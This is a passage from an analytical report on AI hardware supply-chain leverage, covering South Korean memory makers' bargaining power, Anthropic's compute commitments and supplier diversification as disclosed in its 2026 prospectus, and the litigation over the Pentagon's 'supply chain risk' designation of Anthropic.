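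Altman also warned Samsung's executives that some of the demand for AI memory was double-counted and could swing in the short term, while urging them to invest more, according to 임 and 김 (2026), in *[단독]샘 올트먼 "AI 수요 중복 계산, 단기적 기복 있어"..삼성 사장단에 변동성 경고*, a Korean-language report. To see why this matters for leverage, suppose every customer asks each of two equally sized memory makers for all the memory it needs. Each maker would then receive requests for twice what it could supply, even if their combined output exactly met real demand.

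SK hynix's head of HBM sales said in October that customers were asking for more than twice the available volume. Some of those requests could be duplicates, but the shortage is real, because customers are also paying far higher prices. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 121% in 2027, although part of the rise comes from a shift to the more expensive HBM4. Altman also had an obvious interest in persuading suppliers to build more factories without making them too confident of their bargaining position.

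### The $950 billion of partnerships

The July summit produced much larger numbers. Kim Yong-beom told reporters that South Korean and American companies had agreed on $950 billion of semiconductor business over five years. In The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment*, Kim calls the agreements "advance orders for memory chips" and stresses that they are not investments. Kim says customers have promised to buy the extra memory if the makers produce it.

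The documents behind the two largest agreements are less firm than that. *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung and the chip designer Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding, and that SK and Nvidia signed a letter of intent. The NVIDIA (2026) announcement describes "plans" for a partnership and includes a disclaimer that nobody should rely on it for a contract or commitment.

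| Companies | What they announced | Size | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics and Broadcom | Memory, processor manufacturing and packaging | $200 billion | Memorandum of understanding |
| SK Group and Nvidia | Memory, and data centres of up to 2 gigawatts | Over $500 billion | Letters of intent |
| SK Group and other technology companies | Long-term memory supply | Up to $250 billion | "Advance orders", according to Kim |
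| SK Telecom and Anthropic | A data centre | 1 gigawatt | Memorandum to discuss taking part |
| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | Selling Claude to businesses and training engineers | Not stated | Partnership agreement |
| Anthropic with Samsung and SK hynix | Supply deals | Not stated | Signed, according to Anthropic's chief executive |

(Only the first three rows count towards the $950 billion.)

The last row may come closest to a contract between a memory maker and an AI developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the summit that Anthropic had signed supply deals with both memory makers, but gave no volumes or terms. SK's list of agreements from the summit includes only the data centre with Anthropic, so Amodei was probably referring to separate contracts.

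It is also unclear how much of the $950 billion is for memory. Kim described SK's $750 billion as memory supply, but Yi (2026), in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*, reports that it includes the Nvidia partnership, which also covers data centres. Even if all $750 billion were for memory, it would come to $37.5 billion a quarter over five years, about two-thirds of SK hynix's DRAM revenue of about $57 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 2026 prices, the agreements would therefore mostly confirm sales that SK hynix could expect to make anyway. The company would gain protection if prices fell, provided the agreements become contracts that customers can't easily leave.

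### What President Lee asked for

In the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, President Lee (2026) promised that South Korea would be an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain, adopt AI faster than any other country, help other countries build AI markets, and make AI responsible and centred on people. Despite its name, the declaration is a speech. No other government or company signed it, and it sets no conditions.

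Lee came close to the theory of mutual dependence when he said that even the most advanced AI model needs a stable supply of semiconductors, and that semiconductors create new value only if demand for AI is strong. A government preparing to use memory as a chokepoint might have left out the second point. Lee also promised that South Korea would help companies build AI infrastructure "under any circumstances", which is close to the self-restraint that Clayton and colleagues recommend to a dominant state. The promise also makes any later threat harder to believe, or at least more embarrassing to carry out.

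Lee met separately with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Broadcom before the summit. *President Lee Jae Myung conducts sales diplomacy in the U.S* (Choi, 2026) describes each meeting, and these descriptions can be compared with the agreements and the speech.

South Korea's main request was for investment. Lee asked Amodei for Anthropic's "special attention, investment, and contribution", and asked Altman for OpenAI's continued participation in South Korea's AI projects. Kim said that companies had agreed to pursue about 5 gigawatts of data centres. Amodei, for his part, asked Lee to help get regulatory approvals quickly, and suggested that Anthropic might expand its planned gigawatt to two or three.

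Lee told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that deliveries of the GPUs Nvidia had promised South Korea in 2025 were going smoothly. Kim said SK Telecom would also get priority access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest systems. Nvidia's announcement does not mention priority, and *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) points out that the announcement guarantees no volumes either.

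**Model access.** Neither the speech nor the accounts of the meetings contains a request for access to Mythos or any other restricted model. Amodei mentioned agreements with the science ministry under which Anthropic would carry out AI security tests. These could give South Korean officials some contact with advanced models, but the ministry was already working with Anthropic before the summit.

Lee mentioned South Korea's Framework Act on AI, its general law on the technology, and offered to share the country's experience of deploying safe systems. He did not ask any developer to add a safeguard, test a model before release or delay a release.

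Most of what is known about the meetings comes from South Korean officials, who wanted the trip to look like a success. They would have had little reason to publicise a request for Mythos that Amodei had turned down. Lee may also have seen no point in asking Anthropic, since the US government had decided who regained access to the model.

The data centres could eventually give South Korea a different kind of influence. Officials may not know which developer will use an exported memory stack, but they would know who was renting a data centre near Seoul or Ulsan. South Korean law would apply to the building, its power supply and its operator, and Anthropic would have to weigh that before putting several gigawatts of capacity there. SK Telecom would also depend on Anthropic, because a half-empty data centre is very expensive to own.

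### What the United States can withhold

South Korea would have to reckon with the American response if it tried to put conditions on memory. In January 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that memory makers could build in the United States or pay a 100% tariff. The two governments had agreed in November 2025 that any chip tariffs on South Korea would be no worse than those on a comparably large chip exporter, which in practice meant Taiwan. That agreement protects South Korean companies from being singled out, but not from a high tariff on all chip exporters.

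A tariff is poor leverage during a shortage. American buyers have few other sources of HBM, so they would probably pay much of the tariff themselves. Most HBM also goes to Taiwan for packaging and enters the United States inside an accelerator, so a tariff on separate memory chips would not apply to it.

The US government can put more precise pressure on the makers through licences for their factories in China. Samsung and SK hynix both have large plants there that need American tools. They used to have standing permission to import these tools, but for 2026 the US government replaced it with one-year licences. Each renewal gives American officials a chance to ask for something or refuse, much as individual chip licences did with G42. The same officials also control South Korean sales of HBM to China.

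*US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, an opinion article by James Jungbok Lee (2026), describes a Reuters report from early November about a possible $45 billion investment by SK hynix in New York. The company hoped to pay for part of it by making more flash memory at its plant in Dalian, China, which required bringing in American equipment. The Commerce Department was reluctant to allow this because the equipment might expand or upgrade the Chinese plant.

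The dispute is a useful test of how much leverage a strong position in memory gives a company. SK hynix had half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter and was considering building the kind of factory the US government says it wants. Even so, officials were slow to approve equipment for a plant that doesn't make HBM. There is no report that SK hynix threatened to withhold memory. Its leverage was apparently the investment, and the US government had to choose between two of its aims, attracting chip factories and limiting chipmaking in China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, which probably didn't help SK hynix in Washington.

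American pressure can also work without a dispute. Burch reports that South Korean memory makers stored working equipment they would normally have sold second-hand, because they feared US retaliation if the equipment reached buyers linked to China. Because nobody had to make a threat, this resembles Hirschman's influence effect.

The United States has tried to influence where South Korean memory ends up. Under the January 2026 rules for H200 sales to China, exporters could sell the chips only if doing so would not delay orders from American buyers. Burch quotes a member of Congress who complained to Lutnick that American customers could have used the HBM in China-bound chips. Much of that HBM comes from South Korea, but there is no public record of South Korea helping to decide who gets it.

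Military dependence makes the relationship even more unequal. The United States keeps troops in South Korea and is committed by treaty to defend it. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, write that South Korea aligns itself with Washington on security while keeping essential economic ties with Beijing. They add that President Lee has been widening the country's diplomatic options because the Trump administration is unpredictable. A government worried about its main ally's reliability has a reason to want leverage over that ally, but also a strong reason not to use that leverage for something as minor as one company's access to a model.

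### The national model programme

South Korea's fallback is to build a leading model itself. In June 2025 the government announced its "Independent AI Foundation Model" project as a tournament. The government gives the competing teams computing power, data and money for researchers, evaluates them about every six months, and drops the weakest. Fifteen groups applied and five began the first round. Judges based 40% of the score on standard tests, 35% on expert opinion and 25% on user opinion.

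The rules are strict about independence. In the first round, the government disqualified Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, for using components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. It then brought in Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees that spent about $15 million on computing. By September 2026, Motif's newest model was the best openly available one from outside China, ahead of those from Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines. But the government had eliminated Motif in August, after it came first on the tests but last with both the experts and the users. Kan and colleagues found the decision baffling, partly because the users knew which company had made each model and may have favoured famous names.

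LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remained. SK Telecom is therefore developing a domestic alternative to foreign models while trying to rent a data centre to Anthropic. The programme's original budget was about $350 million, but in November President Lee proposed spending 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in 2027 on a national model that he wants to outperform all others. He proposed another 21.3 trillion won for chips, data centres and AI that controls machines, almost twice the 2026 amount.

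Motif's result suggests that a country can train a respectable model for much less than American developers spend. Such a model would keep public services and companies running if the United States cut off access again. It would be a weaker substitute for Mythos, which is valuable to defenders because it finds flaws that other models miss. A model even several months behind could leave South Korea exposed to attackers who have a better one.

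A domestic model would still need American accelerators, because the South Korean designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI remain well behind Nvidia and AMD, according to Kan and colleagues. Huang and other American executives told Lee at the summit that South Korea needed its own model. Huang had a commercial reason for that advice, because a government that trains its own model is a new customer for Nvidia. A few large developers and cloud companies buy most of Nvidia's chips, and many of them are designing replacements.

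### Who has the stronger hand

Chanlett-Avery and Lee call South Korea "indispensable" to AI and put its share of HBM supply at about 90%, somewhat above Counterpoint's 83% for the second quarter of 2026. The behaviour of American companies supports their view. Their chief executives came to meet Lee, OpenAI sought direct supply, and Amodei said Anthropic had signed contracts with both makers. Kim Yong-beom was very likely right when he said in 2025 that OpenAI could not build important parts of Stargate without South Korean memory.

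Kan and colleagues see Nvidia's position as stronger. South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but it can't make a competitive accelerator or guarantee itself a supply of the newest ones. They think Nvidia has probably used this dependence to get favourable HBM prices and large volumes from SK hynix for 2027, in return for helping SK Group and South Korea build data centres. If so, SK hynix's shareholders are paying for part of the country's AI ambitions. However, the prices are Kan and colleagues' own estimate, and SK hynix's 80% operating margin in the third quarter suggests the company isn't in a weak position.

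Memory makers can get high prices, advance orders and perhaps help with factories, because their customers can provide these and gain from doing so. The trade for accelerators is more even, since Nvidia can't finish them without HBM and South Korea can't get them elsewhere. Access to a restricted model is much harder to get in exchange for memory. Anthropic or OpenAI may be willing to grant it, but the US government can overrule them and has several ways to retaliate against South Korea.

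Conditions are also harder to attach once a maker has committed its memory to a buyer, because the threat to withhold it is then weaker. South Korea was in the best position to attach conditions in 2026, while customers were competing for supply through 2029, but its president promised them continued supply.

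## How Anthropic has tried to depend less on any one supplier

Anthropic was already spreading its orders across many other companies when Dario Amodei told the San Francisco summit about supply deals with Samsung and SK hynix. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed account of its position. Companies tend to list even remote risks in a prospectus, so a warning there doesn't mean the company expects the problem to occur. The figures are more reliable than those in a press release because investors can sue over false statements.

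### Memory supply and computing commitments

Anthropic amended the prospectus several times. In the 10 November version, it told investors that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron dominated HBM production and that it could not be sure they would make enough in time, according to the Korean-language report *앤트로픽, 상장 앞두고 ‘HBM 공급 제약’ 명시...SK하이닉스 등 3사 거명* (전, 2026). Anthropic would have less memory if another customer signed an exclusive deal or reserved a maker's capacity, or if a maker changed how it divides its memory among buyers, but none of these involves a maker asking for a say in how Anthropic releases its models.

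By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The table gives the largest commitments that can be matched to a supplier.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased equipment built around Google's TPUs | $125.2 billion over five years |
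| Google | Cloud computing | $121.3 billion |
| SpaceX | Computing on Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | About $108 billion (implied) |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | At least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |

(The Amazon figure is what remains of a combined total for the four cloud suppliers, given by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, after subtracting the other three.)

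No supplier in the table accounts for more than 14% of the total, but Broadcom and Google together account for more than a quarter, and both supply computing based on TPUs. Kahn adds that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice. These contracts secure supply, but they make it harder for Anthropic to threaten to switch suppliers.

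Anthropic says its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on access to ever more computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Running short can be expensive. According to its accounts for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones. It named this as one of two main reasons for an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. A developer short of capacity can therefore pay more instead of turning customers away, as long as someone has spare computing to rent.

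Anthropic can also make up for lost capacity by taking it from its own researchers. Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Suppose exactly a third of its capacity serves customers and a supplier cuts off a tenth of the total. If customers bore the whole loss, the service would shrink by 30%. If researchers bore it, research computing would shrink by 15% and customers would notice nothing, so the cut would harm Anthropic's next model more than the one it is selling.

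### Four kinds of accelerator

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It says it spent years building the software that decides which job runs on which chip. According to Anthropic, this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

The three main cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that these companies might put their own computing needs first, and that they could learn about its business from how it uses their services. The second worry is a commercial version of the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe in finance, because a cloud company can see a rival's demand rising before the public does.

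Using several kinds of chip protects Anthropic against the loss of one chip designer, but not against the loss of a memory maker that supplies them all. A developer that gets a quarter of its new accelerators from each of four designers would lose 25% of its new supply if one designer stopped selling. If all four bought half of their HBM from the same maker and that maker stopped selling, the developer would lose 50%, and adding a fifth designer equally reliant on that maker wouldn't help. TSMC is another shared dependence. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that the final prospectus names TSMC as the manufacturer behind Anthropic's reliance on Taiwan. Chen (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* that most of the few chip and memory suppliers behind Anthropic's capacity are in East Asia.

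Nvidia has a different kind of power, because it decides which customers get its accelerators first when there are too few. Its designs use most of the world's HBM, so its choices affect most of the industry. Nvidia can also offer priority as part of a bargain, as South Korean officials say it did for SK Telecom. It would find it harder to single out Anthropic, which gets many of its Nvidia GPUs through SpaceX and cloud companies and could move some work to TPUs or Trainium. Nvidia can therefore affect how much computing capacity Anthropic gets and when, but this is an imprecise way to influence who may use a particular model.

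### Leasing equipment for its own data centres

To rely less on its competitors, Anthropic has begun to equip data centres itself, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the sites. Anthropic separately arranges the supply of equipment inside, including accelerators, ordinary processors and high-bandwidth memory. It expects the approach to provide a growing share of its computing and to bring "long-term economic advantages".

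Anthropic can obtain machines "directly" without owning them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Under the largest disclosed equipment lease, Broadcom rents Anthropic TPU-based systems for five years. Memory for those systems still passes through another company, but a memory maker could more easily tell that the finished machines were meant for Anthropic.

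Broadcom is also lending Anthropic up to $42 billion to help it lease chips. The loan carries 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, with interest compounding annually, it would owe about $65 billion. Anthropic acknowledges that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Anthropic has reduced its dependence on the cloud companies partly by becoming dependent on Broadcom, which now leases it chips, lends it money and owns shares in it.

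### The June agreement with Micron

On 22 June 2026, Anthropic and Micron announced an agreement that deals with memory more directly. The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* describes a multi-year contract for HBM, ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives. According to the Korean-language report by 박 (2026), *마이크론, 앤트로픽과 맞손…HBM·SSD 공동 설계*, the two companies will also design memory and storage together to save power and make each token cheaper to process. Micron also invested in Anthropic's May funding round and is adopting Claude for engineering, manufacturing and office work.

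Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company's reasons were that the efficiency of training and running Claude depends heavily on memory and storage, and that Anthropic needs a stable supply chain to keep expanding its computing capacity. Brown did not mention pressure from any other memory maker.

Micron is too small to replace both South Korean makers, but Clayton and colleagues' formula implies that the last alternative supplier is worth more than its size suggests. Micron is also the only one of the three that South Korea's government can't give orders to. But it is an American company, so the agreement doesn't protect Anthropic from the US government.

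The joint design with Micron could work against Anthropic's aim of relying less on any one company. If engineers tune a system to one maker's memory, a replacement will need more adjustment and testing. Anthropic can limit this by designing to standards that other makers also meet, but it would then lose some of the gains from working closely with Micron.

### What direct supply gains and what it risks

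A developer that buys its own memory loses the protection of buying indirectly, because the maker can then cut it off without hurting other customers. In return, it gets a contract in its own name, which matters because late buyers may find no memory left. SK hynix has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements, usually for five years, according to 전.

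A hypothetical example shows when the exchange is worth making. A developer needs 100 units of memory in a year when buyers without a direct contract get 15% less than planned.

| Arrangement | Memory received |
|---|---|
| All 100 units arrive through other companies | 85 |
| 20 units under a direct contract, which the maker honours | 88 |
| 20 units under a direct contract, which the maker breaks | 68 |

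If p is the chance that the maker breaks the contract, the developer can expect 88 − 20p units, which is more than 85 as long as p is below 15%. If rival makers could replace some of the missing 20 units, the developer could accept a higher risk. Breaking a contract hurts the maker, so the chance is probably well below 15% in ordinary times. It could rise in a dispute between governments, because a government might order the maker to break the contract.

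A hardware maker could most easily attach a condition about model access before signing a contract, and a long contract delays the next opportunity by several years. Signing with makers in different countries, with renewals in different years, would keep any single negotiation from putting much of the supply at stake.

A semiconductor industry source said that AI companies were buying memory directly to get around the supply bottleneck at GPU makers, and that such deals would grow but did not yet involve large volumes. Newspim, a South Korean news agency, reported in October that direct buying would strengthen Samsung's and SK hynix's position in price negotiations. More buyers competing for the same memory would push up its price, whether or not it gave the makers more influence over models.

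### A chip of its own

Anthropic is also in the early stages of developing its own accelerator. The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing the chip, and the company has reportedly asked SK hynix to supply memory for it. A new accelerator typically takes years to go from design to mass production, so the project can do little to ease the shortages of 2026 and 2027.

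If the chip succeeds, Anthropic will no longer depend on another company's design and can choose its own memory makers. Manufacturing at Samsung would also reduce its reliance on TSMC and Taiwan. But the chip would still need HBM, and Anthropic would have to qualify each maker's memory itself, which Nvidia or Google now does for it.

Using Samsung for both jobs would also give it two ways to put pressure on Anthropic. Suppose Samsung made all of the processors and 40% of the memory for the new chip. Anthropic might be able to replace part of the memory if Samsung withheld it, but losing the processors would stop production, because a design made for Samsung's factories can't simply move to TSMC's. Anthropic could still use TPUs, Trainium and GPUs, which makes its present mix of chips worth keeping even after its own arrives. Samsung would have a lot to lose as well, since a large chip order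 from a leading developer would help its manufacturing business compete with TSMC.

### The suppliers that bought shares in November

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven suppliers or their affiliates bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale at the public price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from the share counts in Cape Fear Advisors' account.

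| Buyer | Investment | Part of Anthropic bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 0.91% |
| Google | $10.0 billion | 0.91% |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 0.23% |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 0.09% |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 0.09% |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 0.09% |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 0.05% |

Some of these companies had already agreed to invest. AMD's purchase met part of its commitment to invest up to $5 billion, made in a hardware supply agreement signed in July, and Google was using an option from an earlier financing deal. Nvidia had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Nvidia was considering investing the same amount in the share offering (*Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

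Samsung and SK hynix were not among the buyers, although all three memory makers had invested in May, as 조 (2026), in *삼성·SK하이닉스 빠진 엔스로픽 반도체 동맹…TSMC·마이크론은 대규모 투자*, points out. The list doesn't show whether they declined or Anthropic didn't ask. It is also weak evidence of a cooler relationship, because each had reportedly put billions of dollars into Anthropic only six months earlier, more than Micron did in November. (SK Telecom's separate stake goes back to 2023.)

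### Whether shares bring influence over releases

The seven buyers received Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as mainly "strategic business partners". If a supplier or other partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become ordinary Class A shares with one vote each.

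Ordinary shareholders have limited power too. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. A memory maker could not outvote this group even if it bought many more shares.

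Contracts could give a supplier influence that its shares do not. The terms that Rijo highlights from the documents filed with the prospectus mostly concern money and ownership. The term that comes closest to affecting releases lets Google make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A developer that needs more revenue to receive funding has a reason to release models sooner or to more customers. But Anthropic can meet a revenue target in many ways, because the target does not specify a model, a customer or a safeguard. The $30 billion also matters less now that Anthropic has received about $118 billion from the November share sales.

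Amazon's contract limits its influence over Anthropic by capping its ownership at 12%. Amazon holds notes that convert into 1.84 billion Class N shares, but the cap limits how many it can convert at a time. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering, presumably because the cap uses a broader count of shares. Without the cap, it would have owned 23.6%.

A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic also loses more money if it carries out a threat. Google's 13.4% stake was worth about $147 billion at the offer price, so a supply dispute that cut the share price by 10% would cost Google nearly $15 billion, though it might recover part of that by winning customers from Anthropic. Micron would lose only $100 million on its November shares from the same fall, little for a company of its size. Shareholdings therefore restrain the big cloud companies much more than the memory makers.

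The clearest case of a supplier affecting a release came in June, when Amazon warned US officials about Fable 5. The Commerce Department, not Amazon, had the power to stop the release. Amazon's size and its relationship with Anthropic may have helped it get a hearing, but its influence did not depend on votes or on withholding computing power.

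## The US military's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic

In February 2026, the US military demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on its use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The label concerned Anthropic as a supplier to the military, but the ban also threatened Anthropic's own supply of computing, much of which it rents from companies that sell to the military.

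### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

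In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs for national security. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it was too important to lose.

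Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the label and the ban on contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

### The broad ban and the formal orders

Hegseth wrote on X that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal orders he signed on 3 March were much narrower. They rested on two laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains.

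The first law, passed in 2010 and now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. It covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The secretary must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier.

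Neither law let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The legal journal Just Security stresses that the 2010 law is "not a sanctions authority". The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorized the broad ban.

| Measure | Who had to comply | What it prohibited | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies | Any use of Anthropic's technology | Unlawful, according to Lin |
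| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Designation under the 2010 law, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 act, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Claude in Pentagon systems and in work on Pentagon contracts | In force |

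In early March, Amodei assured customers that the designation affected only their use of Claude under Pentagon contracts, according to a daily.dev summary. That was a fair reading of the formal order, but Hegseth had not withdrawn his post. In court, the government's lawyers did not defend the ban but declined to accept an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

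### How the ban could have reached Anthropic's computing

Read literally, the post covered the main cloud companies that run Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing to Anthropic, and in December 2022 the Pentagon awarded those three and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. SpaceX, another large supplier by November 2026, launches military satellites. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for about $397 billion, or 44%, of the computing purchases and leases that Anthropic had signed by then.

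Losing a cloud provider would have hurt Anthropic faster than losing a memory maker, because a cloud provider could cut off access to machines Anthropic was already using.

The cloud companies probably would not have complied with a literal ban. By November, Anthropic had committed roughly $108 billion to Amazon, far more than Amazon's share of the $9 billion contract. The difference would have been smaller in February, and Amazon has other government customers to protect, but Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic. They had strong reasons to challenge an order that had no legal basis.

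A literal ban would have caused trouble for the Pentagon too. The same post required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, and the military used Claude through other companies' platforms. If those companies had immediately stopped dealing with Anthropic, the military could have lost Claude long before it had a replacement.

There is no sign that any supplier withheld hardware or computing power. The harm Lin describes came from customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Four technology trade groups, whose members include Amazon and Google, supported Anthropic in court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States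 Department of War*. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more Anthropic shares in November, when one of the two designations was still in force.

The broad ban stood for only 27 days before Lin blocked it, so suppliers had little time to react and may have been waiting for the courts. Contractors with less at stake in Anthropic may be more cautious. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, although the order still in force covers only Pentagon work. A developer can therefore lose business because of an overbroad threat even when nobody enforces it.

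### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the 2018 act (A&O Shearman explains the division). Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to everything else.

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in the military's choice of AI during a war.

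Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, favoured Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public statements, given it no chance to respond beforehand and not met the requirements of the 2010 law. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, who finished it one working day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Lin also read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, which is different from openly insisting on a contract term.

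The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The majority also disagreed with Lin about free speech, attributing the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, "not its speech", in the words of Reason's headline (*Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

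*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, one of the trade groups that backed Anthropic, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

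On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

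The Pentagon might not use Claude again, whatever the court decides. By early October it had told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose other suppliers.

### Who should decide what the military may do with a model

The government's best argument is that elected officials and the law decide what the military may do, and a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) he objects to a supplier of essential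 technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

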